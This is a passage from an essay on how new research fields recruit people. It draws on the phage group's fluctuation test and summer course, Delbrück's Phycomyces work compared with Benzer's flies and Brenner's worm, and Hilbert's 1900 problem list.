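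4. For the variance, the family size has to be squared. The interval adds e^(2τ) × aNe^(−τ)dτ = aNe^τ dτ, which grows rapidly the further back one goes.
5. Adding up all the intervals over the whole growing time t gives

mean = aNt and variance = aN(e^t − 1).

Suppose a culture grows from 100 bacteria to 240 million. Then e^t is 2.4 million and t is about 14.7, so the variance should be more than 160,000 times the mean. A real experiment will show a smaller ratio, because most of the variance comes from very early mutations, which are so rare that a hundred cultures will probably not include one. Luria and Delbrück calculated a lower "likely" variance for a limited number of cultures, which was still far above the mean.

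They first checked that the counting method did not add variation. Ten samples from one well-mixed culture gave an average of 16.7 resistant colonies and a variance of 15, about what chance sampling would produce. They then tested separate cultures, growing 87 small ones in experiment 23 and plating the whole of each with phage.

| Resistant bacteria in a culture | Number of cultures |
| --- | --- |
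| 0 | 29 |
| 1 | 17 |
| 2–5 | 12 |
| 6–20 | 11 |
| 21–100 | 12 |
| 101–500 | 6 |

The cultures had a mean of 28.6 resistant bacteria and a variance of 6,431, about 225 times the mean. If resistance came from acquired immunity, nearly every culture should have had between about 18 and 40 resistant bacteria. A third of the cultures had none, although the chance of that for any given culture would have been e^(−28.6), less than one in a trillion.

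The cultures without resistant bacteria also reveal the mutation rate. A culture has none only if no mutation has occurred in it, so the size of the families makes no difference. If the average number of mutations per culture is m, the Poisson distribution gives the share of cultures with no mutation as

p₀ = e^(−m).

Here p₀ = 29/87 = 0.33, so m = −ln(0.33) = 1.10. Each culture ended with about 2.4 × 10⁸ bacteria, and dividing m by that gives a rate of about 4.6 × 10⁻⁹ per unit of time (Luria and Delbrück give 4.7 × 10⁻⁹). One division takes ln 2, or 0.69, of a unit, so the rate per division is 3.2 × 10⁻⁹, which means a bacterium becomes resistant about once in 300 million divisions.

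The mutation model did not fit the data perfectly. When Luria and Delbrück estimated the mutation rate from the average number of resistant bacteria instead, the same experiment gave a figure about five times higher. It had produced more very large families of resistant bacteria than their theory predicted, perhaps because bacteria mutate more often while they are growing fast. This counts against the details of the mutation model, but it does not support acquired immunity, which predicted much less variation than the simple mutation model did. Luria and Delbrück also left open whether resistance in other bacteria arises in the same way.

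The fluctuation test was a nearly ideal entry problem. Luria had the idea in February, and the journal *Genetics* received the paper on 29 May. A footnote records the division of labour: "Theory by M. D., experiments by S. E. L." Near the start, Luria and Delbrück say they hope the study will encourage quantitative work on other problems of bacterial variation. According to Robbins, many researchers followed and soon found mutations affecting almost every bacterial trait they could measure.

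### Seven viruses and a mathematics test

Delbrück and Luria needed more people to build a field, but Delbrück had no biology students at Vanderbilt University in Nashville, where he taught physics from 1940. He recruited one biologist there, A. H. Doermann. He and Luria also noticed the papers of Alfred Hershey, a microbiologist in St. Louis, and Delbrück invited him to Nashville in early 1943. Delbrück joked that he, Luria and Hershey were two enemy aliens "and another misfit in society".

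Most phage researchers used viruses and bacteria they had isolated themselves, so nobody could tell whether two laboratories disagreed about the facts or were just studying different viruses. In 1944 Delbrück negotiated what became known as the phage treaty, whose members agreed to concentrate on seven phages, T1 to T7, and a single host, strain B of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. In practice most of the work was on T2 and T4. The treaty made phage a model system, a simple organism or set-up that many laboratories study so that they can compare results. Newcomers benefited at once, because any laboratory could check and extend another's results.

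The following summer Delbrück taught the first phage course at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory on Long Island. Its director, Milislav Demerec, was a fruit-fly geneticist who had switched to phages and bacteria after seeing how useful they could be for genetics. The National Academy of Sciences' *Cold Spring Harbor and the Phage and Phycomyces Courses* (1993) lists the entry requirements, which an admission test checked: "facility in the processes of multiplication and division of large numbers", some calculus, and the properties of exponential functions. Physicists would have found this mathematics trivial, though many biologists would not, and the course taught the laboratory techniques that physicists lacked.

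The course ran every summer for 26 years and had well over 400 students. Of the roughly 130 who attended the first ten courses, at least 30, or nearly a quarter, became recognised phage workers or bacterial geneticists. That is impressive for a summer course, but some would surely have entered the field anyway, since people who give up part of a summer to learn about phage are already interested in it. The Academy's memoir says only that the course must at least have confirmed their interest.

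Seymour Benzer finished his doctorate in physics in 1947 and had done early work on the solid-state physics behind the transistor. Harvard's *Benzer Phage System* describes how a book by the physicist Erwin Schrödinger drew him towards biology, and how Luria then told him to take the phage course. Leo Szilard, already an eminent physicist, took the course in 1947 and later recruited others for it. In an oral history, Lark (2015) recalls arriving at Szilard's laboratory with an education but no focus, and leaving with advice to spend the summer at Cold Spring Harbor.

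Schrödinger's book *What Is Life?* (1944) was the closest thing the group had to an advertisement. In it, Schrödinger restated the physical model of the gene from Delbrück's Berlin paper and argued that the gene was a problem for physics. Most biologists took little notice, but the essay *Biophysics* describes a readership of physicists and physical chemists, many of them tired after years of war work and looking for something else to do. Watson, who had trained in biology, said his main incentive was the "legendary figure" of Delbrück that the book evoked.

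*What Is Life?* doesn't mention phages. It made the target question attractive but left readers with no idea how to work on it, which the course taught them. Delbrück's physicists already wanted to know what a gene was, and the entry problem gave them a way to start. In AI safety in 2016, by contrast, many researchers found the target question too speculative, which is partly why Amodei and colleagues offered them concrete problems. Recruits who come for the target question are less likely to be content with the entry problem once they have mastered it.

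Up to 1953, about as many recruits came from the physical sciences as from biology, according to *Return to Caltech* (1993), another chapter of the Academy's memoir. It is hard to say how many of the physicists would have left physics anyway, because the book, the end of the war and the first courses all came within about two years, and *Biophysics* suggests that the war had left many physicists ready for a change.

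The group grew slowly. Its first formal meeting, in Nashville in 1947, drew eight people. From 1950 it met every summer at Cold Spring Harbor, and eventually hundreds attended. Caltech had meanwhile made Delbrück a professor of biology, and his laboratory there became a second base, with students, visitors and seminars several times a week. He insisted that results fit into what one participant called "some form of pretty hypothesis". When colleagues were slow to publish, he locked them up at Caltech's marine laboratory with pencils and paper. They came out three days later with finished papers, which his wife Manny had typed.

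### How a few pairs became a specialty

The sociologist Nicholas Mullins made the group a standard example of how new fields form. In *The development of a scientific specialty*, Mullins (1972) divides its growth into four stages. Harvey (2012) describes and criticises these stages in *Social Research Glossary*.

In the first stage, a few scientists, whom Mullins calls a paradigm group, see a problem in the same new way but may not know one another. In the network stage, they begin to talk regularly in twos and threes, write papers together and take on students. The cluster stage begins when they see themselves as a group, usually around a few leaders at one or two institutions. Finally, the cluster becomes a specialty, with established jobs and a regular way of training people to fill them. Most groups never become specialties. To do so, a group needs a research programme, a place to train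 students, someone to organise the work, and money.

According to Mullins, the course addressed a shortage of people. Delbrück saw in the early 1940s that the usual practice of a professor training a few doctoral students would not produce recruits fast enough to keep up the momentum of his and Luria's first discoveries. A summer course could reach people who already had doctorates and jobs elsewhere.

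Mullins also found that more than 40 percent of the group were physicists and that turnover was high. Careers in the group were often short, and most of the earliest members did not stay. The turnover figures don't distinguish people who went back to physics from those who moved on to bacterial genetics or the structure of DNA, which are very different outcomes for a recruiter. Benzer used his training in phage to attack the target question directly. He devised a system of phage crosses that could detect extremely rare exchanges of genetic material, and used it to map the inside of a gene at a higher resolution than was possible with flies or maize.

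Harvey has two main complaints about this history. The first is that people began to speak of "the phage group" only in retrospect, so its membership depends partly on who later turned out to matter. If historians draw the boundary after the success, the group will look more successful than it was. Harvey also argues that Mullins makes the group's growth seem too natural, when Delbrück, Szilard and other physicists had planned as early as 1933–34 to take over a part of biology. The first complaint is a good one, but the second is hard to reconcile with Delbrück coming across phage by chance or Szilard attending a beginners' course in 1947.

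### From phage to the double helix

The best evidence that the group changed biology is an experiment Hershey and Martha Chase published in 1952. A phage consists almost entirely of protein and DNA, and most biologists expected the genes to be in the protein. Hershey and Chase labelled the protein with radioactive sulphur and the DNA with radioactive phosphorus. They let the labelled phages infect bacteria, then used a kitchen blender to shake off whatever remained on the outside of the cells.

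About 75 percent of the phages' DNA stayed with the bacteria, compared with only about 20 percent of their protein. Less than 1 percent of the parent phages' protein turned up in the next generation. Hershey and Chase concluded that the protein was a protective coat and a device for injecting DNA, and had no function in phage growth inside the cell. They said only that the DNA "has some function".

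Eight years earlier, Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty, at the Rockefeller Institute in New York, had published stronger chemical evidence for much the same conclusion. From one type of pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia, they extracted a substance that permanently transformed another type into the first. Their tests detected DNA but no protein. The immunologist Macfarlane Burnet visited Avery before the paper came out and told his wife that Avery had isolated "a pure gene in the form of desoxyribonucleic acid".

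Wyatt (1972), in *When does Information become Knowledge?*, asks why so little followed from Avery's paper. It appeared in a medical journal that many geneticists did not see, and its title and summary never mentioned genes. This may excuse the geneticists but not the phage group, since Luria knew of the work before publication and both he and Hershey cited Avery's papers at a symposium in 1946. Wyatt points out that Luria's own theory required the phage's genetic material to contain little DNA, and that sceptics could attribute Avery's result to a contaminating phage.

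Wyatt also notices a double standard. Critics objected for years to traces of protein in Avery's DNA, but hardly anyone objected that a fifth of the protein in Hershey and Chase's experiment had stayed with the bacteria. Hershey and Chase's method also could not detect proteins without sulphur, and later researchers found that some essential proteins do enter the cell along with the DNA. Perhaps phage workers believed Hershey and Chase's result more readily because it came from their own organism. The phage treaty made members' results comparable by concentrating their work on one system, but it may also have made it easier to discount results from other systems.

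Erwin Chargaff, a biochemist at Columbia University who did not belong to the group, took Avery's work seriously enough to change his own research. Chemists had thought DNA was a monotonous repetition of four bases (adenine, thymine, guanine and cytosine), which would have made it an unlikely carrier of information. Chargaff showed that the proportions of the bases differ between species. He also found that DNA contains nearly equal amounts of adenine and thymine, and of cytosine and guanine. These are the bases that pair in the double helix.

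Watson and Crick thus drew on several traditions. They used Chargaff's ratios, X-ray evidence from the London laboratory of Maurice Wilkins and Rosalind Franklin, and the chemist Linus Pauling's practice of building molecular models. The phage group contributed Watson and his conviction, not yet widespread, that DNA was the molecule to study. In Oxford in the spring of 1952, Watson read more than 400 microbiologists a letter from Hershey describing the new experiment, and almost no one seemed interested.

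Engineering and Science's profile traces "a fairly direct line" from Delbrück's early work on virus growth through Luria and Hershey to the double helix. Wyatt's diagram of who influenced whom is more tangled, with Avery and Chargaff on one side, the phage group on another and the X-ray workers on a third. The diagram fits the evidence better, but citation counts are a poor way to settle the matter, because Watson and Crick's 1953 paper cited neither Avery's work nor Hershey and Chase's.

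### The quarrel over origins

In the 1960s the phage group began to write its own history, most visibly in a volume of essays for Delbrück's sixtieth birthday in 1966, and others soon objected. The biochemist Seymour Cohen, who had studied how infected bacteria make DNA, held that molecular biology came largely from biochemistry. He and Chargaff originated the joke that molecular biology is the practice of biochemistry without a licence. Greslehner (2023) repeats it in *“Molecular Biology”—Pleonasm or Denotation for a Discipline of Its Own?*, which discusses whether the field is a discipline at all. X-ray crystallographers had a similar grievance, because they had been working out the shapes of biological molecules since before the first phage course.

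Historians have also offered rival accounts. Lily Kay stressed the money and aims of the Rockefeller Foundation, which had decided in the 1930s to bring the methods of the physical sciences into biology. Evelyn Fox Keller argued that physicists gave the new biology authority and a way of talking, as well as techniques. Pnina Abir-Am examined how molecular biologists made heroes of their founders in memorial volumes. In *The molecular vista*, Grote, Onaga and colleagues (2021) argue that historians looked too narrowly at genes and neglected work on membranes, metabolism and nutrition. They say chemistry was a leading concern even in classical molecular biology, although scientists rarely advertised it. They count Gunther Stent, a prominent member of the phage group, among those who were chemists of some sort.

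The argument about Rockefeller money is partly right even for Delbrück. The foundation brought him to America, renewed his fellowship, and then paid half his salary at Vanderbilt on condition that he had half his time free for biology. It also helped fund the fluctuation test. Without its support, he might have spent the war teaching physics full time. But patronage and a good entry problem are compatible explanations. The money gave Delbrück time for biology, and the work he did in that time drew students to Cold Spring Harbor. The foundation also supported many other scientists who founded no comparable group.

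It is harder to credit the phage group with recruiting scientists at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, which had a strong programme of its own. André Lwoff, who led the institute's work on the physiology of microbes, met the group at Cold Spring Harbor in 1946 and was delighted by it, but he had other interests and never took the phage course. Around 1949 he began to study lysogeny, in which a phage lies dormant inside a bacterium instead of killing it. He sent Elie Wollman to Caltech, and many of the Americans later worked in Paris for a time. Lwoff's colleagues François Jacob and Jacques Monod went on to explain how bacteria switch genes on and off. The phage group certainly helped them, but it would be odd to call them its recruits.

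Defenders of the group can reply that these traditions worked on different questions. Stent divided early molecular biology into a structural school, which studied the shapes of large molecules, and an informational school, which studied how organisms store and pass on hereditary instructions. Crystallographers and biochemists had good claims to the structural side. The phage group did most to establish the informational school and trained many of the people who worked in it. The review *Chromosome replication, cell growth, division and shape* divides the credit similarly, between Delbrück's reductionists and Arthur Kornberg's chemists, and says the two groups hardly exchanged information. The website Blue Skies Bench Space goes too far in the group's favour when it traces virtually every lineage of American molecular biologists back to Delbrück, Luria or Hershey. Many scientists have several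 teachers, so a lineage that counts enough of them can be traced back to almost any famous scientist.

What biologists taught and published is better evidence of redirection, and it suggests a slower change than the legend does. Wyatt found that a good genetics textbook of 1952 gave less than a page to the transformation of pneumococcus and did not name Avery. The first eight volumes of the annual *Advances in Genetics*, which ran to 1956, had no index entry for DNA. The change had come by the late 1960s. Olby (1990), in *The Molecular Revolution in Biology*, quotes a group of British experts who in 1968 compared biology with physics in its great years at the start of the century. In the same year, Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory announced in its *Annual Report 1968* that its course on animal cells and viruses would become three courses. Watson, by then the director, was looking for money,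 as the report states, and wrote that many of the most distinguished investigators had taken the summer courses before making their famous discoveries.

The methods spread even further than the people. Maloy (2024), in *Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Courses in Phage and Bacterial Genetics*, credits the courses and their published manuals with spreading new techniques to laboratories around the world. Rajewsky (2026), in *Growing up as an Immunologist Among Molecular Geneticists*, describes how immunologists adopted the basic methods of bacterial and phage genetics in the decades after 1964 and eventually altered chosen genes in mice. By then the phages themselves hardly mattered to most biologists, but the habit of explaining a trait by finding the gene behind it and deliberately breaking that gene had lasted.

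There is a good case that the phage group helped redirect genetics and microbiology, and a weaker case that it redirected biology as a whole. The case is strongest for bacterial genetics, where the fluctuation test and the course came early and other possible influences contributed less, and weakest for the structure of DNA. Nobody can say how much later molecular biology would have arrived without Delbrück, since Avery, Chargaff and the crystallographers would still have been at work.

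Delbrück had hoped that phages would lead to a paradox as deep as wave-particle duality, but they led to a molecule that obeys ordinary chemistry. By the early 1950s he considered phage to be "in good hands" and had begun to look for his paradox in a fungus. According to *Optimism, Persistence, and Our Collective Crystal Ball*, he eventually accepted that living systems follow the known laws of physics and chemistry. Some physicists were disappointed for longer. Mario Ageno had turned from nuclear physics to biology around 1960, and *Mario Ageno and the status of biophysics* describes his complaint in the 1980s that molecular biology had reduced physics to a supply of techniques. The recruits had redirected parts of biology, but towards the geneticists' question about the gene rather than the physicists' question about new laws.

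## Phycomyces, the fruit fly and the worm: three later attempts

Delbrück was one of several phage researchers who took the group's methods to more complicated organisms. Seymour Benzer, who had mapped the inside of a phage gene, moved to the fruit fly *Drosophila*. Sydney Brenner, who had used phages in Cambridge to help decipher the genetic code, chose *Caenorhabditis elegans* (*C. elegans*), a transparent worm about a millimetre long. Delbrück chose *Phycomyces*, a mould. *Deep Reads* counts the worm as a success and credits Benzer with founding the modern genetics of fly behaviour, but says Delbrück spent the last 25 years of his career on the mould "to little avail". The three men had similar scientific habits, so their different results may have come from the problems they offered.

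### A mould that grows towards the light

In an oral history that Caltech recorded in 1978, Delbrück traced his interest in the senses to a microbiology course he took in about 1940. He heard there about bacteria that swim towards light and can detect a 10 percent difference in brightness, whether the light is very dim or a billion times stronger. If I is the brightness and ΔI the smallest difference the organism detects, then

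ΔI / I ≈ 0.1

over the whole range. Delbrück thought that any mechanism able to do this would have to be very simple and very general, and he hoped to find a fundamental law behind it. His student Rod Clayton then measured the bacteria and found that the true range was only about a hundredfold.

*Phycomyces* looked more promising. It sends up stalks, each a single cell several centimetres tall and a tenth of a millimetre thick, which grow towards light, against gravity, into the wind and away from nearby objects. According to Cerdá-Olmedo (2001), in *Phycomyces and the biology of light and color*, the weakest light they respond to is about as bright as a single star, and the light that dazzles them is ten billion times brighter. The human eye has a similar range. A mould has no nerves, but Delbrück expected that the first steps in turning light into a signal would resemble those in animal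 sensory cells.

Newcomers could start by measuring how a stalk's growth responds to light. This suited physicists, because the growing part is a transparent cylinder whose optics they could calculate, and it responds within minutes. In 1954 Delbrück persuaded Werner Reichardt, who was studying vision in insects, to join him. Two years later they published a model in which the cell keeps a running average A of the recent brightness I. The average changes at the rate

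dA/dt = (I − A)/b,

where b is a fixed time, and growth depends on the ratio I/A. In steady light A catches up with I, so the ratio returns to 1 and the stalk grows at its usual speed, however bright the light is. A sudden 10 percent increase raises the ratio to 1.1 at any brightness, which is what the rule above requires. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1993), the model influenced research on other senses. For *Phycomyces* itself, it turned out to be adequate only for adaptation to darkness at normal intensities.

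Delbrück also reused the phage group's way of recruiting. He organised eight *Phycomyces* workshops at Cold Spring Harbor over twelve years, starting in 1965 (or in 1964, according to another chapter of the same memoir). Each lasted about two months, and he led or took part in all of them. The National Academy of Sciences reports that they drew more than 100 people, or about 13 per workshop, not far below the phage course's average of about 16 a year.

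Most of the recruits were physicists, and many came from France, Germany, Japan and Spain. Some stayed in the field for good. Arturo Eslava, for example, helped describe a set of mutants in 1973 and was still publishing on their genes in 2017. But no member of the phage group followed Delbrück to the mould. Phage researchers had excellent problems of their own after 1953, so they had more to lose by leaving.

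### Where the work slowed down

Measuring growth shows how the mould responds to light, but to find the parts of the mechanism, the group needed mutants that responded abnormally. These were hard to get because only about 0.3 percent of the mould's ordinary spores contain a single nucleus. In the others, a mutation that disables a gene in one nucleus usually has no visible effect, because the remaining nuclei still have working copies. Crosses were also slow, because the cell that forms when two strains mate rests for at least two months and can take another month to germinate. A doctoral student could complete perhaps four successive crosses in a year, whereas phages multiply in half an hour.

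All of this was already known in 1953. The botanist Hans Burgeff had struggled with the mould's genetics in the 1920s and decided to persist, because "We cannot eat just the soft parts of the cake of Science". Delbrück's laboratory isolated its first behavioural mutants in 1967, fourteen years after he began. These and later mutants defined ten genes, which biologists named *mad* after Max Delbrück. The group gradually worked around many of the difficulties, for example by grafting stalks together to combine nuclei from different strains.

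From about 1980, laboratories in three parts of the world tried to transform *Phycomyces*, which means making it take up foreign DNA and keep it. Researchers use transformation to show that a particular piece of DNA repairs a mutant, or to disable a gene of their choice. The attempts failed because *Phycomyces* modifies and destroys the DNA. Cerdá-Olmedo, who had worked on the mould since the 1960s, describes more than 20 years of these attempts as wasted and blames them for declining interest in the organism. According to *Genetic Manipulation in Mucorales and New Developments to Study Mucormycosis*, the failure drove many researchers to other species, and a related mould, *Mucor*, replaced *Phycomyces* as the main genetic model.

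Transformation can't explain why the group grew slowly in its first two decades, because attempts at it began after the last workshop. The slow crosses and the lack of an audience better explain those years. Delbrück admitted in a 1969 review that sensory physiologists had come to regard electrical signals as indispensable to their work, and that nobody could analyse them in *Phycomyces*. A good result on the mould therefore mattered less to people outside the group than a good result on phage had mattered to geneticists.

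Delbrück never found the light receptor. By his death in 1981, he and his colleagues had used mutants to rule out one candidate pigment, carotene, and had good evidence for another, a flavin. Idnurm, Rodríguez-Romero and colleagues (2006), in *The Phycomyces madA gene encodes a blue-light photoreceptor for phototropism and other light responses*, identified a receptor gene by looking for a relative of a gene known in another mould, *Neurospora*. The strains that Delbrück's laboratory had called blind had mutations in this receptor gene. Another gene, *madC*, was not identified until 2017. Polaino, Villalobos-Escobedo and colleagues (2017), in *A Ras GTPase associated protein*, identified it using 93 offspring of a single cross and found that its protein probably does not sense light.

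Researchers had meanwhile kept publishing on the entry problem. Cerdá-Olmedo describes a large literature on responses that are easy to measure precisely, and many detailed descriptions of how the *mad* mutants behave, but comparatively few studies of their biochemistry. Newcomers could start on a tractable problem but had hardly any tractable way to get from there to the target question. In 1978 Delbrück said he still did not know whether there was a fundamental law or only "a combination of a number of tricks". The later evidence favours tricks, since the mould covers its huge range of light intensities with two light-sensing systems, one for dim light and one for bright.

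### Flies that would not run to the light

Benzer left phage research partly because Delbrück wrote to tell him that his papers had become boring and that he would no longer read them. Harris (2008) recounts in *Seymour Benzer 1921–2007 The Man Who Took Us from Genes to Behaviour* that Benzer had two daughters with very different personalities and wondered how much of the difference was genetic. He went to Caltech on sabbatical in 1966 and joined the faculty a year later. He chose flies because he could test hundreds of genetically identical ones at once, while testing a single rat in a maze would take weeks.

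Benzer's entry problem was to find mutants that respond abnormally to light. Flies knocked to the bottom of a tube normally run towards a lamp. He built a simple device that separated the runners from the rest and then tested each group again. He had once separated similar molecules in much the same way, by passing them repeatedly between two liquids.

Some invented numbers show why repetition helps. Suppose a normal fly runs to the light in 90 percent of trials and a blind one wanders there in 20 percent. If 10,000 normal flies and one blind mutant go through a single trial, about 1,000 normal flies stay behind, and the mutant is lost among them. After five trials, the chance that a normal fly has run to the light no more than once is

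0.1⁵ + 5 × 0.9 × 0.1⁴ ≈ 0.00046.

That leaves about five normal flies, and there is a 74 percent chance that the mutant is with them. According to Harris, Benzer could learn as much in two minutes as he would have in several months with rats.

In 1967 two groups at Caltech were isolating mutants with faulty responses to light, one in a mould and the other in a fly. Benzer's group, which worked on the fly, made quick progress. Some of its mutants were blind because their light-sensitive cells did not work, and others had faults deeper in the brain. Further searches produced flies that had fits, flies that became paralysed when knocked and flies that could not learn normally. In 1971 Konopka and Benzer described three mutants with disturbed daily rhythms in *Clock Mutants of Drosophila melanogaster*. One had no rhythm, one had a 19-hour day and one had a 28-hour day, and all three mutations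 appeared to affect the same gene.

When Benzer told Delbrück about the clock gene, Delbrück, otherwise one of his strongest supporters, said it was impossible and that he did not believe a word of it. Brenner, Gunther Stent and many neuroscientists also doubted that mutants could reveal much about how a brain works. The new field grew even though some of the most respected phage veterans thought its central idea was wrong.

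Other researchers could easily borrow Benzer's materials and methods. The Brembs Lab's *the benzer counter current apparatus* says the device spread rapidly to many laboratories because it was simple. Geneticists had worked on flies since the start of the century, and an early Caltech account of the project mentions the vast collection of mutants already there, some of which ignored light. Benzer took his method of causing mutations from his colleague Edward Lewis, who fed male flies a chemical in sugar water. Researchers also shared mutants. In *PDA (Prolonged Depolarizing Afterpotential)*, William Pak recalls that Gerald Rubin, who was organising a course on fly neurogenetics, asked him in 1984 for nine kinds of vision mutant, several of which Pak had barely described in print.

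Benzer's approach was less successful with his original question about personality. *Open questions* concedes that his contemporary Jerry Hirsch was largely right that one gene, or a few, cannot explain most behaviour. A mutation can disrupt a behaviour in many uninteresting ways, and most of the well-understood examples affect the sense organs. The clock gene is an exception. Flies have taught biologists a great deal about how nervous systems develop and work, but research on them has done less to explain why two sisters differ in personality.

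### A worm from scratch

Brenner began with a letter in June 1963 to Max Perutz, who ran the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge. He wrote that biologists could not yet break development or the nervous system down into unit steps. He proposed to look for the steps with genetics, and to do so he wanted to "tame a small metazoan organism" (an animal with many cells). According to *Unraveling the mechanisms of synapse formation and axon regeneration*, which quotes the letter, he settled on *C. elegans* because its genetics is easy, its body is transparent under a light microscope, and its small nervous system shows up clearly under an electron microscope.

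Most of these worms are hermaphrodites that fertilise themselves. If a parent carries one damaged copy of a gene, a quarter of its offspring inherit two, so recessive mutations, which stayed hidden in the mould, become visible without a planned cross.

A scientist new to the worm could collect mutants or help describe the normal animal completely. John White traced its nerve cells through more than 8,000 thin slices to produce the first complete wiring diagram of an animal's nervous system. Other researchers followed every cell division from the egg to the adult. These descriptions gave every later laboratory a reference. A student with a worm that moved oddly could look up which cells it should have had and how they should have been connected.

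The early worm researchers had a reputation for generosity. *Deep Reads*, an essay by a worm geneticist, quotes a history of the field that praises its "altruism, cooperation, and general niceness", though the geneticist admits there may be some mythologising. Brenner, Robert Horvitz and John Sulston shared a Nobel Prize in 2002 for discoveries about how the worm's organs develop and its cells die. The worm and the fly were the first animals to have their whole genomes sequenced, as *Caenorhabditis elegans and Drosophila melanogaster as Model Organisms in Biofactor Research* notes, and their use has spread from genetics to almost every part of the life sciences.

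In a lecture at the Royal Society in the early 1970s, Brenner predicted that once biologists knew the ancestry of every cell and the effect of disrupting every gene, they should be able to understand all of development. *Reflections on the past, present and future of developmental biology* gives a first-hand account of the lecture and of the argument among classmates on the way home. Most of them thought the prediction highly unlikely to come true. The essay says they were right, but grants that the worm led to many important general discoveries.

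### Weighing the three cases

The attempts with the mould and the fly were unusually similar, sharing the same year, institute and kind of mutant. But Benzer inherited decades of fly genetics, and Delbrück had nothing comparable for *Phycomyces*. That difference probably doesn't fully explain the outcomes, because the worm also had almost no genetics when Brenner chose it. Brenner did, however, have a laboratory head who backed him for years before the results came in, and it's hard to say how the mould would have fared with a larger and more patient investment.

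The target questions differed too. Delbrück wanted to know how a cell senses light, while Benzer and Brenner could count almost any effect of a gene on behaviour or development as progress. *Neurospora* allows a comparison with the question held roughly constant, because researchers used it to study light responses in the same decades as *Phycomyces*. Its genetics were easier, and it became the leading mould for that work. Its light-sensing genes also led researchers to those of *Phycomyces*. But *Neurospora* was already a standard organism for geneticists by the 1950s, so this comparison can't separate the effect of easy genetics from that of existing strains and maps.

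Some biologists and philosophers put more weight on organisation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026), Rachel Ankeny and Sabina Leonelli attribute the success of the fly and the worm to a package that includes stock centres, shared databases, free exchange of materials and long-term public funding. The National Institutes of Health put both animals on its official list of model organisms in 2000 and had added *Neurospora* by 2007, but *Phycomyces* is not on the list. Listing brought status and money. But funders build stock centres for organisms that are already doing well, and Ankeny and Leonelli describe success and infrastructure as reinforcing each other. Infrastructure therefore better explains why the fly and the worm stayed ahead than how they got ahead.

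Even Delbrück was not quite the same recruiter the second time, because he no longer had Luria. In his 1978 interview, he said he thought Luria, more than himself, had seen that phage needed more people and had pushed for the course. He was also doubtful about recruits who arrived with a technique and asked for a problem to use it on. He said hundreds of physicists had done this, and he advised them to become biologists first and then look around. Still, the attendance at his workshops suggests that he could get people to come well enough without Luria.

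Luck also mattered. When Delbrück, Benzer and Brenner chose their organisms, nobody could have known which ones would later accept foreign DNA. But anyone who had read Burgeff could have predicted that Phycomyces crosses would be slow. A recruiter choosing an entry problem can at least ask what the recruits will do after solving it and how long each step will take. By that test, Phycomyces was a poor choice in 1953, even if it was good for a physicist's first summer.

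## Problem lists: Hilbert in 1900 and his imitators

Whereas Delbrück ran courses and workshops for years to get people working on his questions, the German mathematician David Hilbert relied on a lecture and a printed text. On 8 August 1900, he spoke about the future problems of mathematics at the Second International Congress of Mathematicians in Paris. The 23 problems he published soon afterwards became the best-known list in the subject, and at least two organisations later imitated it with their own lists of 23.

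### Ten problems in Paris, 23 in print

Grattan-Guinness's *A Sideways Look at Hilbert's Twenty-three Problems of 1900* reconstructs the lecture as a modest event. Hilbert was 38 and already a leading mathematician, but he finished his text too late for the congress programme. He spoke in the section on bibliography and history and had time for only ten problems. An American report called the discussion afterwards "rather desultory". The Italian logician Giuseppe Peano remarked that his colleagues had essentially solved one of the problems already, and a German colleague made a point about numerical methods. When Hilbert described the congress to a friend two weeks later, he didn't mention his own lecture.

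Hilbert's list reached a wider audience in print. The Göttingen Academy of Sciences published all 23 problems, a German journal reprinted them in 1901 with three additions, and full French and English translations appeared in 1902. The reviewer for the main abstracting journal only copied out the titles, and missed three of them.

Hilbert thought a problem should be hard enough to tempt mathematicians, but not so hard that it defeats every attempt. When he came to the last item on his list, he explained that he had kept to definite and special problems as far as he could, because these attract people most and often have the most lasting influence. But that last item, the 23rd problem, is a general call to develop further the methods of the calculus of variations, the branch of mathematics that looks for the best curve or shape, such as the slope down which a marble rolls fastest. Hilbert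 thought the subject underrated. Grattan-Guinness asks why he didn't urge the same for every branch of mathematics, and has similar doubts about the second, sixth and fifteenth problems, which call for consistent axioms, a mathematical treatment of physics and more rigour in a part of geometry.

### What a place on the list does

Listing a problem makes a result on it more valuable to a researcher's career. Hermann Weyl, a former student of Hilbert's, wrote that anyone who solved one of Hilbert's problems joined the "honours class" of mathematicians. According to Grattan-Guinness, even a partial solution brings prestige. But listing a problem doesn't make it easier. In the invented example of the researcher choosing her next four years of work, her yearly chance of a result and the time she needs to retrain would stay the same.

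Much of the value of solving one of Hilbert's problems comes from people who can't follow the proof. In 1934 Aleksandr Gelfond and Theodor Schneider independently solved the seventh problem, which was to prove that aᵇ is transcendental whenever a is algebraic and not 0 or 1, and b is algebraic and irrational. A number is algebraic if it solves a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, as √2 solves x² = 2, and transcendental if it doesn't. One transcendental number covered by the theorem is 2 raised to the power √2. A geometer on a hiring committee might not be able to judge the proof, but would know what it meant to have solved Hilbert's seventh problem. A drawback of drawing attention to a few questions is that two people may do the same work, as Gelfond and Schneider did.

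Outsiders can tell that a problem has been solved only if its wording makes clear what counts as a solution. *Solved, Unsolved and Unsolvable*, the Simons Foundation's June 2026 survey of Hilbert's problems, describes several that were not worded clearly enough. Mathematicians now consider the fourth problem, on geometries in which a straight line is the shortest path, too vague to have a clear answer. They disagree about whether a 2020 paper fully settles the fifteenth. Vladimir Arnold and Andrey Kolmogorov solved the thirteenth in one sense in 1957, but later readers suspected that Hilbert had meant something more general. Mistakes in Hilbert's statement of the twelfth probably delayed progress on it.

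An error in the solution to a clearly stated problem can go undetected for decades. Josip Plemelj published a solution to Hilbert's 21st problem in 1908, and mathematicians accepted it until Andrei Bolibrukh found a counterexample in 1990.

### The tenth problem

A Diophantine equation is a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients in which only whole-number solutions count. For example, x² + y² = 5 has a solution, x = 1 and y = 2, while x² + y² = 3 has none. In his tenth problem, Hilbert asked for a process that would determine, in a finite number of steps, whether any given Diophantine equation has a solution. He did not include this problem among the ten he presented in Paris.

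Half of such a process is easy to find, because a computer can try whole numbers in turn and stop when it reaches a solution. But if the equation has no solution, the search never ends, and the person running it never learns that no solution exists.

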